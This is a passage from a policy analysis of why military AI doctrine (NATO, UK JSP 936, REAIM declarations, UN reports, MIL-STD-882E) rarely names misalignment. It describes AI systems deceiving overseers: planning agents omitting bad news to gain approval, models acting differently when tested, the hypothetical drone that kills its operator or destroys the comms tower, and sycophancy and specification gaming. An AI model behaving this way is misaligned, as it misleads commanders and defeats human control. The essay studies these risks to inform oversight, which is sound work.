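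All this works best for AI that the ministry builds or commissions. A commercial general-purpose model has already been trained by its supplier for many customers, and the ministry may never learn what behaviour that training rewarded. JSP 936 tries to address this by requiring "compelling arguments" that third-party components have not undermined confidence in the product, and documented provenance for all training data. Few developers of large models disclose such information. The cover note says that the directive in many ways represents an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

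The directive concedes that nobody may be able to explain how a system reached an individual decision, but concludes that "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." It therefore relies heavily on testing. This is sensible only if a system behaves the same way in tests as in service, which a scheming model would not do.

### The earlier British strategy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) is more conventional. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, wrote in the foreword that AI-enabled systems threaten British security "in the hands of our adversaries". A later chapter states the same view more directly: "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat".

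Between those two statements, the strategy gives four reasons why AI-enabled forces might "display unexpected behaviours": somebody intended the behavior, several systems interacted in an unexpected way, an enemy attacked or manipulated the system, or the system malfunctioned. A disposition acquired in training doesn't fit comfortably into any of them. The passage is mainly about crises, in which one side might misread what the other side's machines are doing, so there was less reason to consider what a machine was doing to its own side. It also treats loss of control as a step toward escalation, warning that reduced human involvement in operations, "or even control over" them, could create spirals of violence.

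The strategy also tells policymakers to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise", but doesn't identify them. The discussion that follows covers fake videos that might paralyze national decision-making, shortages of computer chips, new weapons of mass destruction and escalation at machine speed. Nothing in the text connects the existential risks to the software the ministry was planning to buy, though the ministry published the strategy in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and it would be unreasonable to expect a chapter on agents.

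### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Before the first summit, in The Hague, the Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on artificial intelligence* (2023) described the risks as "a lack of human control or escalation of violence". At its close, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, said there was still time "to keep AI from spiraling out of control", according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). Hoekstra seems to have meant AI as a whole developing faster than governments could respond, rather than a particular system that its operators can't stop.

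The text that countries signed was milder. In its Call to Action, REAIM (2023) listed concerns about unreliability, human involvement, unclear liability, unintended consequences and unintended escalation. The list includes no enemy, which is unusual for a defense text. The reason is probably diplomatic. More than 60 countries signed, including the United States and China, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, and rivals can't easily sign a text that treats one of them as the danger. Leaving out enemies could have made more room for risks from a country's own systems, but the concerns listed are general.

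At the same summit, the United States put forward its own framework, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration covers military AI generally and comes closest to misalignment in its governability formula, which is about switching off systems that show unintended behavior. This formula also appears in the Pentagon's principles of 2020 and NATO's of 2021. Other governments mostly adopted the American wording, so its repetition is weak evidence of broad agreement.

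REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), from the second summit, in Seoul, sorts risks by origin. It lists design flaws, unintended consequences (including those from biased data and algorithms), misuse or malicious use, and the interaction of AI with conflicts between states, which could lead to an arms race, miscalculation or escalation. A learned disposition would have to count as an unintended consequence. The document also calls for particular attention to decision-support systems for combat operations, as well as to weapons and cyber operations, so it covers the kind of software in Maven. Its firmest language on control, however, concerns decisions to use nuclear weapons.

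The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and its declaration goes furthest. In the first paragraph REAIM lists the risks of military AI as "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". Three later passages are relevant too:

- Risk assessments should consider "unanticipated, emergent behaviours".
- Fast advances, including artificial general intelligence "or even Artificial Superintelligence", may outpace the methods for assuring that systems work as they should.
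- States, industry and academia should support research on interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does.

The declaration never connects these points into an argument about misalignment, though a reader already worried about it could. In that argument, a system becomes too capable for its tests, behaves in a way nobody anticipated, and escapes control, and researchers look inside it to find out why. The declaration lists "loss of control" between bias and escalation without saying what would be controlled, so the phrase could refer to a system or a crisis. Its warning about superintelligence is about assurance falling behind, and appears in the same sentence as cyber threats and adversarial manipulation. The declaration also asks states to tie each system to "defined use cases", which has the same drawback for general-purpose models as NATO's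 principle.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that fewer countries supported this text than the earlier ones, and that the declaration left out three of the five core recommendations from the expert commission the summits had set up. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states, without the United States or China. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that delegates blamed tensions between Washington and its European allies for some countries' hesitation. There is no sign that the words "loss of control" put any country off, but the two countries with the strongest AI industries have not endorsed the only summit text that contains them.

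### The United Nations

UN talks on military AI dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons until the General Assembly widened the subject in late 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Secretary-General then asked governments for their views, focusing on areas other than those weapons. The resulting UN report, also titled *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarizes and prints replies from 31 states, including China, Russia and Britain but not the United States.

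One concern in the United Nations summary is that systems will become more autonomous and people will lose control of them, "especially in the context of the use of force". This wording allows for other uses, but governments still emphasized force in an exercise meant to look beyond autonomous weapons.

A separate list of twelve technological risks includes "Unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters" as a different item from malfunctions, design flaws, data poisoning and poorly trained models. This distinction is sharper than any in NATO's strategies or the summit texts, because it covers systems that might misbehave without breaking down. But like the American directive's definition of failure, it could exclude a model that learned to win approval, since that model may not have diverged from any parameter its designers set.

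The same list covers automation bias in poorly trained operators and "excessive reliance on external providers". With the report's separate concern about malicious use, each of the five sources has at least one entry that might fit it. General-purpose models get much less attention. The summary of challenges mentions generative AI once, as a civilian application that could "add complexity and uncertainty to a conflict situation". Governments thus saw it as something that would enter a war from outside, although some were already putting it into their own headquarters.

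Ioana Puscas's 2023 taxonomy for UNIDIR divides AI risks into those of the technology itself (safety, security and human-machine interaction) and those to international security (miscalculation, escalation and proliferation). Misalignment would belong under safety, which suits it better than NATO's section on adversaries.

Secretary-General António Guterres raised human control again in September 2025, telling the Security Council that humans "must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions" (UNRIC, *A debate moves from fiction to reality*). A headquarters could technically follow that rule by having an officer approve every strike, even if a model decided which facts and options the officer saw. Governments have had a forum where they could raise this problem, since the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial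 intelligence and international peace and security*).

### China's papers for the UN weapons talks

China signed the call to action at The Hague while recommending that countries work through the UN. Its position is clearest in its papers for the UN's weapons talks. In 2018 it gave those talks a list of five characteristics that define a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon is lethal, acts with no human involvement throughout its task, cannot be terminated once started, and kills indiscriminately. The fifth characteristic is "evolution", which means that the device learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

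That last item is close to the concern of AI safety researchers, which is remarkable for a diplomatic paper written before large language models became widespread. It has little practical effect, because it is one part of a definition so narrow that hardly any real weapon would meet it, and a planning agent could not. China's 2021 position paper covers military AI as a whole, but it asks for human control only over weapons. It calls on countries to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and to make sure people can halt them at any time. Neither paper deals with a model used for office work that does what people ask but subtly slants its advice.

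### A drone that turned on its operator

The best-known description of misalignment at a defense conference came in May 2023, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone assigned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. The operator sometimes said no, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator, according to The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023). Hamilton said that when trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

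The Air Force denied that any such test had happened (Verdict, *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*). Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that "this is a plausible outcome" (Jalopnik, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*).

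A thought experiment isn't evidence that anything happened, but the logic of this one mostly holds up. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, encounters *n* sites, and has an operator who forbids a fraction *v* of the strikes. An obedient drone earns 10*n*(1 − *v*). A drone that has removed the operator earns 10*n*, which is 10*nv* more. With 20 sites and 30 percent of strikes forbidden, the difference is 60 points, so a 50-point penalty for killing the operator would not be enough. The necessary penalty grows with the length of the mission, and even a very large one would not deter the drone from attacking the tower instead.

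The story also depends on assumptions a good engineer would reject. The simulation has to include the operator and the tower as things the drone can hit, and the drone has to happen upon hitting them during training. Most importantly, the drone has to be able to fire without permission. If its weapon stays locked until permission arrives, it gains nothing by killing the operator. For a drone, then, Hamilton's scenario is partly a design fault with a fairly simple fix. A planning agent is harder to fix this way. The division did require approval for every plan, but its agent had learned to get plans approved.

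The public discussion left open whether a reward for destroying targets could teach a system to get around its operator, which was the question that concerned an officer in charge of testing. As Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out, the society had published its own summary of the talk under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", after the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. TWZ's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* made the same comparison. People then argued about whether the test had taken place, and once the answer was no, the story became one about a colonel's mistake. Hamilton probably didn't help by presenting the story as a reason to talk about ethics, because that gave testers and buyers a reason to leave the matter to somebody else.

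Other officers probably concluded from the episode that raising the subject in public was risky, though this is a guess, and defense officials have certainly discussed AI safety since. But the story led people to picture misalignment as a weapon that openly attacks its own side, which is the most dramatic form of misalignment and one of the easiest to detect.

### Control over what?

The table shows what each text covers, how close it comes to addressing misalignment, and what it seems intended to keep under human control.

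| Text | What it covers | Nearest approach to misalignment | Control over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2021 | All military AI | "unintended behaviour" | Any system, once it visibly misbehaves |
| NATO, 2024 | All military AI; mentions foundation models | "Safety concerns" | Not stated |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | All military AI; the relevant passage is about crises | "unexpected behaviours" | Military operations, to prevent escalation |
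| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | All military AI, including planning software and language models | Training must meet the "intent" of requirements | A system's operation and effects |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | All military AI | "unintended behavior" | Any system, once it visibly misbehaves |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | All military AI, including decision support | "unintended consequences" | The use of force, above all nuclear weapons |
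| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | All military AI, including decision support | "loss of control"; "emergent behaviours" | Unclear: a system or a crisis |
| United Nations, 2025 | Military AI beyond autonomous weapons | "loss of human control"; "unintended behaviour" | Mainly the use of force |
| China's UN papers, 2018 and 2021 | Autonomous weapons in 2018; all military AI in 2021 | A weapon that evolves beyond expectations (2018) | A weapon |

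Only the A Coruña declaration and the UN report list loss of control as a risk, and neither connects it to a general-purpose model. The UN report mentions generative AI only in a separate passage. NATO's revision and JSP 936 also mention general-purpose models, but they don't use the phrase "loss of control". A ministry that follows the UN wording will therefore look for problems when a weapon fires or a commander orders a strike, whereas the division's agent did its damage in a draft about trucks two days earlier.

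## Institutional reasons why the risk goes unnamed

Officials seldom explain why a category is missing from a list, so any account of this omission is partly inference. The Pentagon's 2020 principles did not treat a system's learned dispositions as a separate concern, years before Maven used language models, so a recent development cannot be the original cause. A good explanation also has to allow for exceptions, since "loss of control", "steerability" and "rogue behavior" have all entered official use since 2025.

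### Planning against an enemy

Defense planning usually starts from a threat. Planners choose an enemy, estimate its capabilities and intentions, and ask intelligence agencies to fill in what they don't know. An office then gets the job of countering the threat and a budget to do it. Misalignment doesn't fit this process because nobody intends it and there is no foreign program to watch, so it is unclear which office should deal with it.

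If this explains the omission, official texts should mention bad dispositions mainly when an enemy causes them, and they largely do. The Pentagon's cybersecurity guide attributes badly trained models to badly protected data, and NATO put its one strong sentence on safety under a heading about adversaries. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code for general-purpose models, takes some care to avoid this habit. In cybersecurity, "threat modelling" generally means working out how an attacker might get in. The chapter's glossary uses "risk modelling" instead, because the other term has "a specific meaning in cybersecurity".

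Rivalry between states may make defense establishments even less likely to name this risk. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 governments have come to treat AI policy as a zero-sum contest in which restraint is unpatriotic. An officer who warns about the military's own models could then seem to be arguing for delay. Abiri is writing about regulation in general, so it is only a guess that the argument applies to defense staffs.

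The main objection is that armed forces plan for many dangers that no enemy causes. After the submarine USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy set up a program to certify that its submarines' hulls and seawater systems were sound. Nuclear forces follow a two-person rule so that no one, whatever their motives, can act alone with a weapon. Directive 3000.09 lists malfunctions and coding errors alongside enemy attacks.

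So the lack of an enemy can't be the whole explanation, and the lack of a disaster may matter as much. The Navy's program followed a sinking, but no misaligned model has yet caused a publicly known military catastrophe. Forces adopted the two-person rule without waiting for a disaster, but it guards against a familiar danger, a person who goes wrong. Safety offices know how to look for a broken part, and security offices know how to look for a disloyal employee, but a model that competently writes misleading plans fits neither description.

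A defense text can still name the danger. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June and which is not law, lists the incidents that would concern the Pentagon. They include foreign spying, supply chain attacks and data poisoning, as well as deceptive behavior by a model, "unauthorized autonomous action", and a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make it work.

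Even this bill partly falls back on older categories. It would require a senior official's written approval before the Pentagon fields a "high-consequence" application, and a catch-all clause extends that label to any use that risks death or major mission failure if the system "malfunctions, is misused, or is employed outside approved constraints". The division's agent did none of those things. (The bill's definitions do mention mission-critical logistics, so the agent might qualify that way.)

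A new Pentagon team could also take responsibility for misalignment without having to attribute it to an adversary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that this team, which will assess and oversee AI models, will develop the standard framework that section 1533 of the 2026 defense act requires. It may not have money or staff to work on misalignment, however. The claim that misalignment lacks a budget or an intelligence requirement is based on the wording of policies rather than on budgets.

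### The legacy of the autonomous-weapons debate

Governments have historically discussed military AI "through the lens of autonomous weapon systems", as Bruun and colleagues put it. The main forum has been a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. In 2025 the group met for ten days and went through a draft text. Delegates argued over whether to keep the word "lethal", as China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted. They also argued over whether a weapon must identify targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. Most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

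These questions are mostly about how a weapon comes to attack a target and what part a person plays in it. Planning software would easily pass a test of whether a person approves each use of force, because an officer signs the plan. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think software that recommends targets and courses of action has received so little scrutiny because officials presumed, wrongly in their view, that human judgment stays intact when a system shapes a decision but doesn't carry it out.

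Scholars acquired the same habit. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes military AI ethicists for concentrating on physical autonomous weapons and giving too little weight to loss of control. It cites, as one example, Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument that such weapons create a responsibility gap, because no person could justly be held responsible for the deaths and a machine is not a moral agent. Sparrow's argument is about responsibility after an act, so it gives engineers little help in finding out what a system is disposed to do. The reference entry *Warfare* (September 2026) is still about lethal autonomous weapons, despite its broad title.

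If this explanation is right, rules on weapons should address unexpected behavior more carefully than rules on planning software. This is the case in the United States, where Directive 3000.09 requires testers to analyze emergent behavior in weapons, but guidance for officers using planning agents is mostly voluntary.

But the weapons debate has widened without misalignment becoming a standard topic. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the debate has expanded since 2023 to targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine drew attention to decision-support systems. The Seoul summit document of 2024 covers such systems, but the closest it comes to misalignment is "unintended consequences". Conversely, China's 2018 paper was entirely about weapons, yet it described a device that learns to exceed people's expectations. The weapons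 debate therefore explains fairly well which systems officials examined, but less well which dangers they looked for.

The risk may go unnamed partly because the research is young. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses gradual disempowerment, in which people give up control in steps too small to notice, and calls for exploratory work to define it formally, even for military systems alone. Officials can hardly write a test for a risk that researchers have not yet defined. This explanation is weaker for misalignment, which civilian rules already define well enough to use.

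### Separate rules for civilian and military AI

The EU's civilian AI rules do not cover purely military use. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24* justifies this on the grounds that national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties and that defense policy is subject to public international law. Meanwhile, the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public summary of the act, warns that the most advanced models could "escape human control".

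The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of only four specified systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its list of tendencies that could cause such risks begins with "misalignment with human intent". European civil servants have therefore had a usable official category for misalignment since the code came out in 2025, but the AI Act does not require defense ministries to apply it to military systems.

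This separation is less complete than it looks because the exemption covers AI systems, whereas the code applies to the companies that provide models. If a company has signed the code, which is voluntary, and sells one model to hospitals, banks and an army, it would still assess that model for loss of control. Its testing also has to reflect how it expects customers to use the model, including the tools the model can reach. But the company may not know what an army has connected to the model on a classified network, so the combination of engineers' reports and convoy schedules in the division's headquarters could easily go untested. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal site, adds that the boundary is hard to apply because national security and public security are difficult to tell apart.

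Expert reports divide the subject in much the same way. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) left military applications to "other fora" and gave lethal autonomous weapons as its example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a full section on loss of control, which identifies three features of a deployment that affect the danger:

- **Criticality:** how important the systems are that the AI interacts with.
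- **Access:** what resources and tools it can reach.
- **Permissions:** what it may do without asking.

Its examples of critical settings are energy grids, financial systems and digital infrastructure. An agent that plans a division's battle would score high on the first feature and possibly on the other two.

In November, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) excluded military applications more openly. The conference is a China-based organization, and the report had contributors from Huawei, Tencent and the University of Cambridge. It lists loss of control among catastrophic risks and calls military applications "an important part of AI safety governance", but states that it does not examine them. It then assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI, without considering their armed forces.

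Civilian experts leave military AI to military forums, and those forums have spent most of their time on weapons. A military planning agent can fall outside both discussions, even though it may run on the same model that the civilian experts are worried about.

The three main proposals in the US Congress for regulating advanced AI keep roughly the same division. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The three are a revised FRONTIER Act; the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft; and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

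Under this design, the bills would affect a commercial model before the Pentagon gets it, but probably not what the Pentagon then does with it. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act suggests the same. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is about AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes duties for developers, who would report serious safety incidents to a civilian under secretary and could remove national security details from their public reports. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. It is uncertain whether a version of a model made solely for classified work would count under any of the three, and that will depend on definitions Congress can still change.

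Congress handles military use of AI separately from civilian use. Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee, and Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June on a separate Democratic bill about the military's use of advanced AI and on a broad civilian draft.

All of this shows that the division exists, but its role in causing the omission is doubtful. The Pentagon published its principles in 2020 and NATO in 2021, before the AI Act and its military exemption existed. The exemption also only removes an obligation. European ministries are still free to copy four lines from a civilian code, and Britain wrote its own demanding rules for military AI. The division explains why nobody makes ministries consider misalignment, and perhaps why the people who know most about it are rarely involved, but not why ministries haven't borrowed the idea themselves.

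### Leaving the model to its supplier

A ministry that buys a general-purpose model can set the model's instructions and decide what data it receives, but the supplier has already done the training that formed its tendencies. Officials might naturally regard those tendencies as the supplier's responsibility.

If so, contracts and policies would likely cover access, price and changes to the product, but contain little about what the model is inclined to do. Memorandum 11 mostly fits this pattern because it has firm rules against companies altering or withholding a model. Gillibrand's bill also seems to be written on the assumption that suppliers will know about worrying behavior first, since such behavior counts as an incident only if it "was not previously disclosed to the Department".

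AI developers may not disclose or test enough to justify relying on them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained that AI companies had not been entirely open about cases in which they lost control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). The signatories were campaigning for binding rules, so they had reason to put the point strongly. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations, also notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the commercial models inside military software may not have been tested enough for security and reliability.

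The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic counts heavily against this explanation. Officials cared a great deal about what a supplier's model would and wouldn't do when they thought the company's limits might hinder a commander. They seem to notice a model's dispositions when these lead to an open refusal, which any user can see. A disposition to leave out bad news causes no such conflict, and may even make the model more popular for a while.

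The timing also makes it unlikely that dependence on suppliers started the omission, though that dependence probably helps sustain it now. In 2020 the Pentagon was mostly buying narrow systems for particular jobs, and could have asked much more about how their builders trained them.

### What ministries may know in secret

Defense ministries may also have assessed misalignment and classified the results. Memorandum 11 refers to a forthcoming classified annex, and an intelligence agency that found a bad disposition in a deployed model would be unlikely to announce it. Secrecy can also affect outside researchers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists as one risk of military AI that university laboratories can come under classification rules that limit what they publish. These points make secrecy plausible in general, but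 they are not evidence that a secret study of misalignment exists.

If ministries keep most of their work on misalignment secret, a ministry's public silence is weak evidence that it isn't studying the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ministry is equally likely to be studying misalignment in private or not. If it is, it stays silent in public 70 percent of the time, and if it isn't, 95 percent of the time. Observing silence then lowers the probability that the ministry is studying misalignment only from 50 percent to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42 percent.

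Secrecy is a much weaker explanation for why the *category* is missing. The public documents discuss jamming, spoofing, decoys and data poisoning, all of which are more useful to an enemy than the bare statement that a trained model may pursue the wrong aim, which companies and universities have already published many times. A ministry could name the risk and still classify every test result.

Governments also publish on the subject. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a July 2026 incident report from the UK government's AI Security Institute as one of several recent high-profile cases of loss of control. The institute has fewer secrets to protect than a defense ministry, but its report shows that a state can discuss such an incident in public.

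The strongest objection to confining the warning to a classified annex is that most people who use GenAI.mil will never read it. The officer who approves the division's plan needs to know that an agent may have learned to leave out bad news. If that warning exists only in a secret assessment, the ministry may understand the risk, but the officer could still approve the plan without learning that the ammunition will arrive a day late.

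## Whether misalignment is only another kind of unreliability

Ministries may also leave misalignment off their lists because they believe the lists already cover it. On this view, a model that hides bad news is a system that fails to perform as required, and armed forces have decades of practice in dealing with such failures. Critics reply that the methods for handling unreliable equipment rest on assumptions that hold for brakes and radars, and fairly well for ordinary software, but not for a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

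### How the Pentagon rates dangerous software

The best support for relying on existing categories is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which sets out how programs should find and reduce hazards in anything from a truck to a computer network. GlobalSpec's standards catalog entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists a version amended in September 2023 as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that the amendment carried out part of a plan to reduce civilian harm, that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow if senior officials approved it. The ratings below use the 2012 text.

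Under the standard, a hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident involving death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Engineers rate it by severity and probability. The top severity, "catastrophic", covers anything that could kill a person or cost $10 million or more. The severity rating doesn't depend on the cause, so a cracked weld and a misaligned model that could each kill one soldier get the same rating.

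For software, the standard mostly replaces probability with the amount of control the software has over the hazard, which engineers combine with the hazard's severity. Defense programs usually write software for one application, so they have no long record of failures from which to estimate a rate, as they would for a pump. Slides published by NDIA, a US defense industry association, list the steps: start with a hazard, decide how much control the software has, look up the resulting "software criticality index", and check whether the team did the analysis and testing required for that index.

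The index runs from 1, which requires the most work, to 5, which requires none. If a team leaves index 1 work unfinished, the software's contribution to the system's risk is recorded as high. The program manager must then pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk, and a user representative must agree before anyone accepts the risk.

### One model in two jobs

Suppose the division uses one model for its ammunition convoys, and the hazard is that a loaded truck drives onto the weak bridge and collapses it. Someone in the truck or under the bridge could die, so the severity is catastrophic no matter how the division uses the model.

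At first the model only recommends routes. Before a convoy leaves, officers check each route against the engineers' reports, a separate table of bridge limits and a patrol's findings. Later the division buys driverless trucks and lets the same model control them, and nobody can notice a wrong turn and stop a truck in time.

| Use of the model | Software control category | Severity | Criticality index | Required work |
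|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, with several independent checks | 3 (redundant fault tolerant) | Catastrophic | 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| Adviser whose output is merely influential | 4 (influential) | Catastrophic | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| Autonomous controller | 1 (autonomous) | Catastrophic | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |

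The "influential" category doesn't really fit the adviser, though a busy program office might prefer it because it avoids the design analysis. The category is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere uses only for minor accidents, but a bridge could kill somebody.

The adviser gets category 3 only because the system around it includes "several redundant, independent fault tolerant mechanisms". If the officers stop checking the bridge table and the patrol's findings, and instead read only the model's summary of the engineers' reports, those mechanisms are gone. No category describes a persuasive adviser whose only check is one hurried reader. The nearest is probably category 2, semi-autonomous, which at catastrophic severity has index 1, the same as the controller. So an assessor using the standard can treat bad advice as seriously as bad driving, provided they examine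 closely where the checks get their information.

Moving a system from adviser to controller adds only one required task, code analysis. That is a substantial safeguard for a hand-written program, but the code of a large neural network is mostly instructions for multiplying numbers, and the network's tendencies are in those numbers. In a Navy presentation, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) asked what architecture, design or code analysis would mean when the developer barely understands how the network works. They said that safety engineers know AI affects safety but have no suitable set of tasks for checking it, and that troops assume the system is safe.

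### The case that existing categories suffice

A defender of the standard could accept all of this. If a team can't analyze a neural network, the work stays unfinished and the recorded risk stays high, which is about right. The manager then has a reason to keep the model away from the trucks without needing a theory of why it might misbehave.

Engineers can also plan for software failure without knowing its cause. According to another NDIA presentation, they typically set the probability of software failure to 1 in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then ask whether the rest of the system would prevent the accident even if the software failed. This approach covers misalignment, coding errors and sabotage alike.

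The standard also ranks remedies. The best is to design the hazard out, for example by not sending loaded trucks across weak bridges. The next best are changes that reduce the danger, followed by engineered devices, then warnings, and finally procedures, training and signs. Under the standard, teams should avoid relying only on procedures and training for hazards that could kill. A safety engineer would therefore already object to a plan whose only safeguard is an officer reading it carefully. A barrier that weighs each truck before the bridge stops an overloaded one regardless of why the model sent it.

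Governability adds a way to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior, whatever the cause. A separate category for misalignment could even do harm if assessors spent their time arguing about whether a model had a wrong aim instead of installing safeguards.

A program has to follow the standard only when a solicitation or contract requires it, so an officer who drafts a convoy schedule on a general portal may never trigger an assessment. Late ammunition is also not in itself an accident under the standard's definition, although it can lose a battle. The Army has a broader idea of risk. In *The Calculus of Caution* (2024), Swanson, the deputy assistant secretary responsible for Army software, defines it as the possibility that an AI-related event keeps the Army from achieving its objectives. That would include guns left without ammunition. But the framework Swanson describes is mainly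 meant to protect AI from enemies, and it sorts systems largely by how much harm would follow if someone compromised them.

### Three ways to learn the wrong aim

In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways classify misalignment separately from enemy attacks and list several forms of it. Each form has a different mechanism, and an engineer could find an older name for each.

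In specification gaming, training rewards a slightly wrong measure. Suppose drones can confirm 90 percent of strikes on parked trucks but only 30 percent of strikes on mobile missile launchers. A targeting system that earns a point for each confirmed strike averages three times as many points per strike by recommending trucks, even if the commander would rather destroy one launcher than ten trucks. The system works very well by the standard it was given, and an engineer would call the problem a badly written requirement.

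Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. Suppose training rewards a convoy planner for ammunition delivered, which is what the division wants, but the main road was also the safest road in every training exercise. The goals "get the ammunition through" and "use the main road" then produce the same plans and earn the same reward. Against guerrillas who mine main roads, a planner that learned to use the main road will calculate the fuel, timings and escorts correctly but still send the convoy into the mines. The older name for this is poor robustness, and the White House already requires robustness in Memorandum 11.

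Sycophancy comes from training on people's approval, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. For example, if a commander mentions that she would like to cross a river at dawn, a sycophantic agent might slightly lower its estimate of enemy strength on the far bank. Officers would probably call this bias, or recognize it from some of their human colleagues. They can test for it by giving the agent the same intelligence twice, with the commander's stated preference reversed the second time, and checking whether the estimate changes.

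Rosen and Anderson-Samways include a fourth form, a tendency to recommend escalation because the system weighs tactical gains and neglects political consequences. Defense documents have long covered escalation, usually as something that happens between two sides. Here the tendency to escalate lies in one side's own software, so a ministry could classify the same bad recommendation as an escalation risk or as a fault in its own system. The existing labels therefore cover a good deal, and the argument depends on whether the methods behind them still work.

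### Five assumptions behind the methods

**Failures are random and not directed at an end.** The timing of a worn bearing's failure doesn't depend on how much harm it will do. Software errors aren't random in quite this way, because the same input usually produces the same error, and the Pentagon's standard already makes no attempt to estimate their probability. Misalignment differs from both because its errors serve an end. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 reports, of which 20 contain seriously bad news, and leaves out 20 reports in all. If the omissions are random, it should leave out 0.4 serious reports on average. If it has learned that reporting bad news lowers its approval, it might leave out all 20. Its overall error rate is 2 percent either way, but the harm in the second case is about fifty times greater. An average would hide the difference, though a tester could find it by sorting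 the errors by how much they matter, as good testers already do.

Everyone accepts that behavior under test predicts behavior in service only imperfectly. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system can pass the Pentagon's seventh level of technological readiness, a prototype demonstration in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. More varied tests narrow this kind of gap. But if a model behaves well because it has recognized a test, more tests that it can recognize provide very little evidence of how it will behave in service.

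Engineers have already dealt with machines that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only then, and researchers caught the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators needed better tests but arguably no new theory of engines, which gives some support to defenders of the existing risk categories. But the analogy is limited. People at Volkswagen wrote the deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it. The cars also could not get better at detecting tests as the tests improved, while a more capable AI model might.

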